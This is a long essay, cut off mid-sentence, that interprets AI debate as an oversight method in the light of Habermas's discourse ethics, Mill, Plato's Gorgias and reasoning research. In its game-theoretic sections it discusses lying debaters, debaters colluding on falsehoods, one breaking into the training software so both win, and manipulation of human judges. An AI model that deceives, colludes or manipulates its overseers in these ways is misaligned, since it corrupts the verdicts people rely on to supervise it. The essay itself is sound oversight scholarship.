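# AI debate before human judges as a way to restore discourse between equals

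## Habermas's better argument and the AI debate game

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Two systems of equal ability argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may know far less than either of them, decides which one is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in 2018.

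The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worked for decades on the question of what must be true of a discussion if reasons alone are to settle it. He argued that only what he called the force of the better argument should move people in such a discussion. AI debate can be seen as a way to protect that force where it is weakest, by giving a person who cannot match a superior reasoner a second one to contest the first. This is an interpretation. Irving, Christiano and Amodei argue from the incentives of a two-player game and from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how hard they are to solve or to check.

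### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas was born in 1929 and died on 14 March 2026, as Moulson reported in *Influential German philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026). He set out his mature theory in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). The theory centres on a distinction between two ways of dealing with other people. In strategic action, a person tries to get their way by influencing others, often by talking to them. In communicative action, the speakers aim at an understanding that all of them could accept for reasons.

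The same words can be communicative or strategic. A colleague who says that a project will run late may want the team to look at the evidence and agree on a new date, or to frighten the team into dropping the project. The second use works only if the listeners mistake it for the first. Habermas concluded from cases like this that strategic speech could not exist without communicative speech. Most commentators think he failed to prove this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas*, though several of them keep the distinction. Critics also object to his habit of describing strategic actors as selfish loners, since people who act strategically can cooperate quite stably. The distinction needs neither claim, because it depends on whether the speaker seeks agreement based on reasons or an effect on the hearer.

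Habermas held that a speaker who wants to reach an understanding raises three "validity claims" at once: that what they say is true, that it is right for them to say it in this setting, and that they mean it. Suppose a stranger at a frozen lake tells a skater that the ice is thin. She can reject the remark as false because she measured the ice this morning, as out of place because the stranger has no right to give her orders, or as insincere because she suspects he wants the lake to himself. By speaking, the stranger implicitly guarantees that he could give good reasons for the remark if she asked, and she remains free to answer yes or no.

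Philosophers have disputed whether there are exactly three such claims. Andreas Dorschel pointed out that a hearer can also reject an utterance for its volume or its style, and Joseph Heath argued that only the claim to truth is built into the meaning of what people say. For questions with a factual answer, the claim to truth matters most in any case.

Habermas thought that people understand an utterance when they know what would make it acceptable, so a hearer needs access to the speaker's reasons even to understand fully what the speaker means.

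### The ideal speech situation

Most of the time nobody asks for the reasons behind a claim. When somebody rejects one and the disagreement blocks what the parties were doing, they can stop and argue it out. Habermas reserved the word "discourse" for this kind of talk, in which people offer reasons to convince everyone involved to accept a disputed claim.

Some rules of discourse are logical, such as consistency. Others require speakers to assert only what they believe, and to justify it on request or explain why they will not. A third group protects the exchange from pressure and inequality, and Habermas borrowed his best-known list of these from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, introduce or question any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from exercising these rights.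 Together, such conditions make up the ideal speech situation, in which only reasons would determine the outcome.

The phrase about the better argument comes from the same line of thought. In discourse, wrote Habermas in *Legitimation Crisis*, published in German in 1973 and in English in 1975, "no force except that of the better argument is exercised", and the participants have no motive left except a cooperative search for truth. A quarter of a century later he still used a version of it. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, a text from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*, wrote of "the unforced force of the better argument" and listed four features that matter most in argumentation:

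- nobody who could make a relevant contribution is shut out;
- all participants have an equal opportunity to contribute;
- participants mean what they say;
- communication is free of coercion, so that only the better reasons move people to say yes or no.

Habermas wrote mainly about moral and political norms, but *Legitimation Crisis* applies the same standard to factual assertions. The rules of argument differ, but the goal in both cases is a decision based on reasons. He did not think agreement guaranteed that a factual claim was true. In 1998 he wrote that a statement may be false however well people have justified it, and that whoever asserts it takes on a duty to defend it against all future objections.

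Habermas also did not think that real conversations meet the conditions. He told Krüger and Demmerling in *Kommunikative Vernunft* (2016) that he regretted the term "ideal speech situation", which he had first published in 1972. He called it quite misleading because it makes a set of assumptions sound like a thing. He was interested in the fact that people cannot argue seriously without making these assumptions, even where the facts contradict them, because arguing would be pointless for someone who believed none of them. People who argue suppose that the others are answerable for what they say, that everyone is talking about the same objects, and that only good reasons count.

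### When one side reasons far better

Read as a list of rights, the rules let everyone question any assertion but don't require that everyone be able to tell which assertions to question. Yet the ideal needs some such ability. For the better argument to persuade hearers because it is better, they must be able to follow it, compare it with the alternatives and notice its weaknesses. Here, "symmetric discourse" means discussion in which the participants are equally able to make, question and test claims.

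A patient's only adviser is a brilliant specialist, who recommends an operation. The patient can ask whatever she likes and take her time, and the specialist answers patiently and sincerely. The conversation meets nearly all the formal conditions for discourse. But she can ask only the questions that occur to her, and she doesn't think of the one that would expose a mistake, perhaps about how a particular trial chose its subjects. When she does raise a doubt, the specialist has a reply, and she can't tell whether it is sound or merely fluent. She eventually agrees, but her agreement may rest on the specialist's reputation or confident manner, or on having run out of objections.

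The specialist may well be right, and the patient may be sensible to trust her, since a good surgical record is a reason to believe a surgeon. But the record is evidence about the surgeon, and it would support a mistaken recommendation as firmly as a correct one. The merits of the argument did not persuade the patient, who would have said yes to a worse argument delivered equally well. If the specialist also had something to gain from the operation, nothing in the conversation would protect the patient.

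People can usually close ordinary gaps in knowledge with slower explanations, a second conversation or a few evenings of reading. Habermas's idealisation allows argument to continue indefinitely, and the patient could study medicine if she had unlimited time, but she has only until Thursday. Study might not close the gap at all with an AI system that reasons far better than any human.

She could also bring in an equally able second specialist who disagrees with the first in front of her. This specialist knows which question to ask about the trial. The patient still has to decide without knowing any more medicine than before, but she hears each doctor's case after the other has tried to refute it. AI debate uses the same arrangement, with machines in place of the doctors.

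### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) came to the design by a different route in *AI safety via debate*. They began with the ways people can teach a machine what they want. For some tasks, such as labelling photographs, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. For others, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. Few people could steer an oddly built robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. For harder tasks, even a full explanation leaves the person unsure, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the criticism of that criticism. In debate, the systems continue attacking each other's arguments until the judge has enough to decide.

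In its simplest form the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The last part makes the game zero-sum. If one debater wins with probability *p*, the other wins with probability 1 − *p*, so each can gain only at the other's expense. The judge in this version is a human who follows a plain instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The question might be whether to interview a job applicant, with her résumé and links to her past work attached. If there is too much material for the judge to take in, the debaters may show small pieces of it, provided they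 cannot falsify them.

The judges' verdicts train the debaters. Irving and colleagues proposed self-play, the technique behind the strongest programs for Go and chess, in which a system improves by playing copies of itself. At the start both debaters argue more or less at random, so a slight improvement is enough to win. Each improvement gives the other side a harder opponent. Training needs more debates than human judges could read, so another model would learn to predict their verdicts and replace them most of the time. Once training is over, the system can stop at the second step and give its answer without a debate. The hope that this answer will be honest rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Results from complexity theory suggest how hard a question a limited judge could decide in principle.

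Several of the rules differ from those of courtrooms and debating clubs. Each debater picks its own answer, so nobody orders it to defend a falsehood. A debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered. When an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, the judge can require the debaters to state their confidence in each piece, and a weak piece then counts against the debater who offered it only if that debater overstated it. A debater may also say that a question is too hard to answer, and the judge should reward this if the debater can defend the claim against an opponent who disagrees.

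### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. The debaters are Alice and Bob, and the judge is the person who wants the holiday.

Alice opens with Alaska. The judge learns little from this answer alone, because she cannot tell whether a better destination exists. Bob answers with Bali, which sounds warmer, and if the game stopped here he would win. Even in a game this short, if the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, Alice can win only by opening with the best one, since Bob will otherwise name a better one.

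The judge's ranking may be wrong, however, because she may have overlooked something. In her second statement, Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska now looks like the better answer. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali back in front. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns.

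When the game ends depends on whether the debaters, who know more than the judge, believe they can still change her opinion, not on how certain she feels. After Bob's first answer, she might have been sure of Bali because she had forgotten about the passport. After Alice's objection, she might have been just as sure of Alaska because she did not know about the faster passport service.

The debate leaves out many relevant facts that a friend giving advice would mention: Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, it is February, and Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. The debaters follow only one of many possible lines of argument, and each is supposed to pick the strongest reply at every step. They must also keep to that line. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, even though Hawaii might be an excellent suggestion, because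 Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, the choice she was defending. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. But they are interested in the end point of training, where each debater already has the best arguments available and changing position amounts to admitting defeat.

Alice could instead have argued that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, so nobody can answer the question with confidence. To beat that argument, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that, in the judge's eyes, no advantage of Alaska offsets.

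OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which introduced the paper to a general audience, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jurors could not have produced the testimony themselves, but they may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

### Consultancy

To test whether the second debater makes a difference, researchers compare debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer the experimenter has assigned to it, right or wrong, and the judge may question it before deciding. In the medical example, the patient would consult only one specialist, who may have been told to recommend the wrong treatment.

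Assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time imitates the position of a supervisor who cannot check a system's work or tell from it whether the system is being honest. If the consultant always defended the right answer, a judge could look accurate just by agreeing with it. When the assigned answer is wrong half the time, a judge who always agrees is right half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

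Experimenters who test debate assign sides too. Irving and colleagues recommended making one debater honest and the other a liar, reasoning that if the honest one beats every liar, a system trained to win would become honest. In 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person in ordinary language, so they proposed giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, as a substitute for superior intelligence. This is called the information gap, and a common form of it is a text that only the debaters have read.

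The information gap also makes a judge working alone a poor comparison for debate. A judge who has not seen the text will do badly without help, and almost any informed helper could improve the score by passing on a few facts. Consultancy keeps the question, the judge, the information gap and an adviser who wants to persuade, but removes the opponent. If judges are right more often after debates than after consultancies, the opponent is the most likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because a debate also gives the judge a case for each answer, while a consultant argues for only one.

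In Habermas's terms, the judge in a consultancy has the right to question any assertion but must do so without help, whereas in a debate a participant as capable as the speaker does the questioning.

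## The case that debate restores a discourse of equals

With a second debater, each debater has to speak in front of someone who can tell a sound answer from a fluent one and who gains by pointing out the difference. This makes symmetric discourse possible again, though only between the two debaters. The judge is no more capable than before, just as a patient does not learn medicine by seeing a second specialist. But she now only has to decide whether one debater has found the weak point in the other's argument, rather than find it herself in an argument that is beyond her.

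Irving and colleagues illustrate the difference with the board game Go. A novice who sees a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, cannot tell whether the move is good. If a second copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the points herself, though she still relies on the players for every move. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate grew out of Christiano's search for ways to break complex questions into simpler ones, with each argument and reply reducing a large question to smaller parts that somebody can judge. Arguments in ordinary language may not break up as neatly as a game of Go, and some may be too large for any judge to follow.

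Some researchers have described the aim in terms close to Habermas's, though they were discussing supervision rather than discourse. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hoped that every answer people rely on would trace back to a point where a human fully understood why it was correct, so that people would defer very little to the model. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), including Irving, describe the aim more practically as having a second superhuman system point out flaws in the first one's outputs. The paper sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate for safety.

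Habermas's own account of argumentation includes competition. In 1998 he described it as "a cooperative competition for the better argument", in which proponents defend their claims against opponents. He called it cooperative because everyone involved wants to reach agreement. AI debaters are trained to win rather than to reach agreement, and this is the source of the most serious objection to interpreting debate as a discourse of equals.

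### The rules of discourse in a debate

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, people can reasonably treat a discussion's outcome as valid only while they can presume that the discussion met Habermas's conditions well enough, and any violation they discover casts doubt on the outcome. So when AI debate violates a condition, it matters whether the violation gives anyone a reason to distrust the verdict.

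Debate breaks the rule that anyone able to speak and act may take part. Two debaters speak, and in the simplest version the judge only reads. This exclusion would be serious on a moral or political question, because the people affected have a say in what counts as an acceptable answer. On a factual question, it does harm only if an outsider knows something that neither debater would bring up. Two capable opponents should between them raise whatever helps either side, but a consideration that favours some third answer may never come up, because it helps neither of them.

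Debate helps most with the right to question any assertion. In the simplest version the judge cannot ask anything, but Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, later let judges ask questions and make requests to steer the debate. The opposing debater knows better than the judge what to ask, and questions the other side on her behalf, much as a barrister cross-examines a witness for a jury. A debater also has a selfish reason to justify its claims when challenged, since a judge who sees it dodge will probably vote for the other side.

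The rule that anyone may introduce any assertion holds between the debaters but not for a silent judge, who learns only what the debaters choose to mention. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, the debaters have some freedom to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. An opponent has a reason to object to a slanted selection only when the slant might decide who wins.

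Habermas's rules also let everyone express their attitudes, desires and needs. This matters for a question such as where someone should go on holiday, because the answer depends on what she enjoys, and debaters who cannot hear from her have to guess. If she is the judge and can interrupt with her preferences, most of this problem is solved. The rule hardly matters for a question such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, because the answer does not depend on anyone's preferences.

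Habermas's remaining rule forbids both external and internal coercion. Nobody threatens the judge, and she may vote as she pleases, but a superior reasoner might find words that work on her fears or habits without giving her any reason. Irving and colleagues took seriously the possibility that a strong system could talk a human into doing something dangerous. They proposed keeping statements short, so that manipulation would take many turns, and letting the other debater win by pointing it out. The judge's protection against manipulation therefore also depends on the opponent.

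The debaters are much less free. A debater who changes position midway loses, and experimenters usually choose its initial answer too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned each debater a true or false statement and required it to argue consistently with that statement throughout. They did so because models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on one position and repeat each other in different words. In the kind of discourse Habermas had in mind, converging for good reasons would count as success.

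The judge in a debate exercises few of these rights herself. A representative exercises them for her, so the arrangement is only as good as the representative's ability and willingness to expose a falsehood.

### Why lying might be the harder job

Irving and colleagues argue that the usefulness of debate depends on one central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A true answer already fits the facts, but a liar has to make a false one fit wherever the opponent challenges it, and each invention adds something else that has to fit.

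Irving and colleagues built a website to try debate with people in all three roles. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. The players can say anything and draw rectangles to mark places in the picture, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat and marks a small rectangle whose centre, she says, is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle, so Bob needs another explanation. The argument narrows until they disagree about one particular pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left. Alice then reveals that pixel. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely difficult as long as the players knew how to play. They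 did not run a formal experiment.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with machines as both debaters and judge. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which they could not falsify. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images, where winning meant beating all nine possible false answers.

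That figure depended on making the liar announce its false digit at the start. When the liar could leave its claim open and adapt as the game went on, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time. Lying in this game was hard largely because the liar had to stick to one claim, which is also why debaters state their answers before they argue.

Most of the lies that succeeded led the network to classify the digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because the rules allowed the programs to reveal only pixels that lay on the strokes of the digit. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest program would have had to show a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, which the rules didn't allow. So the central claim can fail even in a tiny game if the honest side can't show its refutation.

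Checking pixels also settles disputes in a way that words often cannot. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early theoretical paper, contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy. On questions like the last two, misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to beat the correct answer. Irving and colleagues agree that experiments are needed to determine whether the claim holds in a given setting.

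### From the claim to honest play

Irving and colleagues hope that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Reaching that result from the premise about lying requires several more assumptions.

Suppose one debater states an answer and the other attacks it. If the answer is false, the attack succeeds with probability *r*. If the answer is true, the attack has to be bogus, and it succeeds with probability *f*. A debater who lies then wins with probability 1 − *r*, and one who tells the truth wins with probability 1 − *f*. Honesty pays whenever *r* is greater than *f*. A successful attack on a lie takes three things, so *r* is itself a product:

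*r* = *s* × *w* × *j*

Here *s* is the chance that the opponent finds the flaw, *w* the chance that it is willing to expose a flaw it has found, and *j* the chance that the judge accepts the rebuttal. If *s* is 0.9, *w* is 1 and *j* is 0.8, then *r* is 0.72, and honesty is the better strategy as long as bogus attacks on true answers succeed less than 72% of the time. Refutation doesn't have to be certain, as long as it works more often against falsehoods than against truths.

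The value of *s* depends on equal skill. A much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Self-play addresses this by using the same network on both sides, but if the debaters take turns, one still has to speak first. Irving and colleagues suggest having them speak simultaneously, or holding each debate twice with the order reversed. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous statements because earlier work had found that taking turns can bias the judge towards whoever speaks second.

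Equally skilled debaters may still not be skilled enough. Two copies of one network have the same blind spots, and a flaw that neither can find will go unchallenged. Irving and colleagues also considered giving each debater access to the other's internal computations from earlier turns. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Such access would not help with an honest mistake that both debaters make.

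Opposed interests keep *w* high. Because the game is zero-sum, a debater who lets a lie pass gives up a chance to win. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest would require an independent test of honesty, which nobody has. Irving and colleagues warn that debaters under such a shared reward could collude on false statements that sound consistent.

The rules make only the score zero-sum, however. Two trained systems might both prefer some outcome in the world, such as people believing a certain false answer, to winning the debate. Neither would then expose the lie, *w* would fall to zero, and lying would carry no risk. Irving and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which one debater breaks into the software so that both win forever. They propose that the other debater report the attempt, but it will do so only if it isn't already colluding.

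The judge affects both sides of the comparison. Irving and colleagues proposed that she automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues point out that if lies are easier to refute than truths, the best strategy under this rule is never to lie. But the rule works only if she recognises that a debater has been caught. People suffer from belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge has always believed, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. In that case *j* is low where she most needs help. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or teaching people to judge.

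A judge can fail by being too stubborn or too easily persuaded. One who never changes her mind rejects good and bad rebuttals alike, so *r* and *f* are both zero. One who finds every rebuttal convincing accepts the bogus ones too, so *f* is 1 and honesty can never give a debater an advantage. For debate to favor honesty, lies must be easy to refute and truths must also be hard to make look false to that particular judge.

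### Mill on hearing both sides

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who knows only their own side of a question knows little even of that. He thought people should hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and who would do their utmost for them, not just from their own teachers, who would supply replies as well. An adviser who reports the objections to their own view decides which ones to mention and how strong to make them sound. A consultant does too, however many questions the judge asks.

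Two further remarks in the same chapter fit debate even more closely. Mill did not expect open argument to convert committed partisans, and thought it might even harden them, but he believed it benefited the calmer, less involved bystander who listens to both sides. He also thought very few people can judge well between two sides when only one has an advocate present. The first remark supports separating the judge from the contestants, and the second is close to a prediction that judges will do badly in consultancies.

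AI debaters fit Mill's description less well when experimenters assign their sides, because one of them may be defending an answer it would otherwise reject. Where an important truth has no living opponents, Mill wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise, but he treated this as a substitute for real opponents. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some evidence that the difference matters for machines. If models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, that advantage would favour the truth only on questions where their beliefs are true.

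Mill was thinking mainly of morals, religion and politics, where he believed truth depends on weighing conflicting reasons. In mathematics, he thought, all the argument is on one side. He also had in mind people of roughly comparable ability arguing across whole societies and over generations. His argument gives a reason to want a second advocate, but no evidence that a listener can tell which of two far cleverer advocates is right.

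### Are people better at judging arguments than at making them?

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, proposed that the function of human reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments meant to persuade other people. On their theory, people are biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, because they look for support for what they already think and can leave objections to others. They are more demanding when they evaluate other people's arguments, because they stand to lose by being misled. If this is right, debate gives the human judge a task that people do well, which is evaluating arguments.

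The Wason selection task shows that recognising an answer can be easier than finding it. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about 10% of people solve it alone, according to *Reasoning as a social competence*. Mercier and Sperber point to group experiments in which the figure rose to as much as 80%. Once one member explains why the 7 matters, the others can usually see it.

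Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) more directly tested the difference between producing and evaluating arguments in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated what they took to be other people's arguments about the same problems, but one of these was their own. Among the participants who did not notice this, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written earlier. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong, so they were not merely being hostile to other people's arguments.

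A serious weakness of this result is that it leaves out about half the participants, who told the researchers afterwards that they had spotted the trick. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* reported that these people tended to have done well on the logic problems. Those who remained may have been paying little attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention alone would not explain why they rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones. But the result describes the less careful half of the sample, so it doesn't show that careful reasoners judge other people's arguments better than their own.

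Habermas wanted reasons to work independently of the speaker's status. Mercier and Sperber (2019) suggest that respect for a speaker affects how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not how they judge it once they have made that effort. In an experiment they report, equally strong arguments were attributed to either highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people rated them. This fits the hope that a judge can set the debaters' authority aside, though failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one.

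They illustrate the point with a mathematical proof, which convinces a competent audience equally well whether it comes from a scoundrel or an honest person. The judge in an AI debate is not competent to assess the whole argument. The people in these experiments could check a short piece of reasoning for themselves once they saw it, and members of a group could talk until they understood. The theory supports debate only if the debaters narrow their disagreement to a point that the judge can check in the same way.

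### What should happen if this is right

If the opposing debater does the questioning that the judge cannot do, judges should be right more often after debates than after consultancies. The advantage should come mainly from cases in which the consultant defends the wrong answer, because an opponent could expose the flaw. When the consultant defends the right answer, an opponent adds little and may confuse the judge.

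The verdicts should also become more accurate as both debaters improve. This prediction is riskier because skill helps both sides. Better debaters find more of the flaws in false answers, which raises *r*, but they also build more plausible attacks on true ones, which raises *f*. Honest argument gains only if *r* rises faster than *f*. Researchers can vary persuasiveness without knowing which answer is true, as Khan and colleagues did in a 2024 experiment. Greater persuasiveness should improve the judge's overall accuracy in debate but not in consultancy, where a more persuasive adviser should help her when it is right and harm her about as much when it is wrong. If accuracy in debate stays flat or falls as the debaters get better, their skill is helping them win for some reason other than the truth of their answers.

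## The objection that a contest to win is not discourse

A debate could meet all of these predictions and still be a poor example of what Habermas meant by discourse. The debaters are trained to win rather than to agree, and in his terms, talk aimed at winning is strategic action, however many good reasons it contains.

### Debate as strategic action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction to an earlier contrast in Habermas's work, between choosing efficient means to an end and coordinating with other people through shared norms. A trained debater closely fits the first description, because at each turn it searches for the statement most likely to win. If a true statement and a false one would sway the judge equally, its reward does not favor the true one.

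Habermas had no objection to competition, but he expected the competitors to be sincere. *The Rationality of Legal Discourse in Habermas's Discourse Theory*, by the argumentation theorist Eveline Feteris (2003), lists the rule against asserting what one does not believe among those he thought necessary for "a search for truth organized in the form of a competition". A debater told to defend a wrong answer may break this rule with its first statement. Even a debater that picks its own answer will, if it is trying to win, pick the one it can best defend to its particular judge, whether or not it believes that answer.

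The debaters also never change their minds. When experts talk among themselves, listeners can learn a good deal from a concession. If one specialist hears another's objection to the trial and admits to having missed it, the patient learns something she could not have worked out for herself. In a debate, she can infer nothing from continued disagreement, because a debater keeps disagreeing whether or not the objection was sound. She can infer little even from a resignation, because a debater decides whether to resign based on what it thinks will sway her.

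Habermas pictured argument as a proponent trying to convince an opponent. AI debaters do not try to convince each other. Each addresses the judge, who serves as an audience and is the participant least able to find fault with what it says.

A defender of debate can dispute that arguing to win is strategic. Solum (1989), a legal scholar who thought the First Amendment should protect communicative speech and not strategic speech, described strategic behaviour as using speech to "manipulate, coerce, or deceive". A debater that has the right answer and gives its real reasons does none of these things, even if it gives them only to win. On this narrower definition, the objection applies only to the debater that deceives. But both debaters get the same kind of reward, and whether it makes them honest depends on which deceptions the judge would believe.

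### The pastry cook and the doctor

Plato raised this worry about the judge in the *Gorgias*. Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. Socrates gets him to agree that an orator is more persuasive than a doctor only to people who know no medicine.

Socrates then compares rhetoric to pastry cooking and calls both flattery. The cook pretends to know which foods are best for the body, but knows only which ones please. Socrates says that if a cook and a doctor had to compete over who understood good and bad food, and the judges were children or men with no more sense than children, the doctor would starve to death. Near the end of the dialogue, he imagines the cook prosecuting the doctor before a jury of children. The cook reminds them that the doctor has cut them, burned them, starved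 them and made them drink bitter things, while he has given them all kinds of sweets. The doctor can truthfully reply only that he did it for their health, and the children shout him down.

The doctor in this trial has nearly everything that debate offers an honest speaker. He hears the charges and may answer them, and his answer is true. The answer fails because the children cannot connect a bitter drink today with feeling well next week. In the notation used earlier, the chance *f* that a bogus attack on a true answer succeeds is close to 1. Adding the cook as a second speaker has made things worse, since the children might otherwise have done what the doctor told them.

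One reply is that the doctor argued badly. He appealed to health in general, which the children could not see. He could have pointed to a boy on the jury who took the bitter drink last month and is now running about again, which the other children could check for themselves. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters will look for points like this and keep arguing until the dispute depends on something the judge can verify. Some questions may have no such point. Even when there is one, a judge who can verify it may still side with the more pleasing speaker, so researchers have tested how much rhetorical style sways human judges.

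The patients Gorgias boasted of persuading needed the treatment, so his rhetoric led them to the right decision. But they understood the medical reasons no better afterwards, and he could presumably have persuaded them to have the wrong operation just as easily.

### What Habermas conceded about courts

Courts ask lawyers to argue in front of people who know less about the case than they do. Most of us accept this, although each lawyer wants to win and would have argued the other side if it had hired them first. If reasons can decide a trial while the lawyers act strategically, perhaps they can decide an AI debate as well.

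Habermas changed his mind on this point. In 1971, in an exchange with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he treated legal proceedings as strategic action, which does not aim at rational agreement. Alexy objected that a legal process is a restricted form of rational discussion. According to Feteris, a note in the first volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action* records Habermas's change of view, and from then on he counted legal processes as communicative action. Feteris (1999), in *Habermas' Theory of Communicative Rationality*, connects the new view with the idea that legal procedure makes up for the shortcomings of ordinary discussion.

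The shortcomings are that people differ in power and competence, they have motives besides finding the truth, and nobody has settled how the discussion should begin or end. A court limits the argument to the law in force, certain subjects, certain people in fixed roles, and a limited time. Habermas holds that a trial is impartial because a neutral judge hears both sides, rules determine who has to prove what, and the judge must justify the decision. None of this requires the lawyers to want agreement. Feteris reports that in *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German in 1992, Habermas took codes of procedure to set the limits within which the parties can deal with the law strategically.

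In the same book he rejected Alexy's further claim that legal argument is a special case of moral argument. He thought legal decisions must also fit the existing legal order and a society's political understanding of itself. That dispute is about how law relates to morality, and it does not change the concession about courts.

AI debate shares much of this procedure. The judge has no stake in either side and hears both, and the roles and the length of the debate are fixed. But at least in the simplest version, the judge only names a winner and has no duty to give reasons. A lawyer who loses in court can read the judgment, look for a mistake and appeal. Juries give no reasons either, but a trial judge controls what they hear.

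Courts also restrain the advocates. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or offer evidence the lawyer knows to be false. Lawyers must also disclose binding legal authority that hurts their client if the other side has not mentioned it. Witnesses testify under oath and can go to prison for perjury. These penalties come from outside the contest, so a lawyer who wins a case by lying may later lose the licence to practise. In AI debate, the only penalty for a lie is losing, and it applies only if the opponent exposes the lie and the judge believes the opponent.

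Debate has a partial substitute. In some debates, the rules guarantee that the evidence shown to the judge, such as pixels from a photograph, is genuine, but they guarantee nothing about what the debaters say it means.

To enforce a duty of candour, developers would need a way of catching lies that doesn't depend on the judge, and if they had a reliable one they would have much less need for debate. They could check debaters on questions with known answers and hope that good conduct carries over to other questions. But most experiments require a debater to assert a wrong answer, which a candid debater could not do. A defence lawyer who knows that the client is guilty can test the prosecution's case without asserting innocence, because the burden of proof is on the prosecution. A debater defending one of two answers cannot do this unless the designers give one side the burden of proof and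 let the other criticise without defending an answer.

Habermas's concession therefore helps defend debate against the charge that partisan motives alone disqualify a procedure, but it gives much less support to a contest that relies on the contestants to stop each other from lying.

### Models arguing against their own beliefs

Lawyers routinely argue for claims they don't believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues examined what happens when language models do the same. They used questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas but also matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each of 300 questions five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that a model answered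 inconsistently, which left 145. A fifth, weaker model judged the debates, with no human judges.

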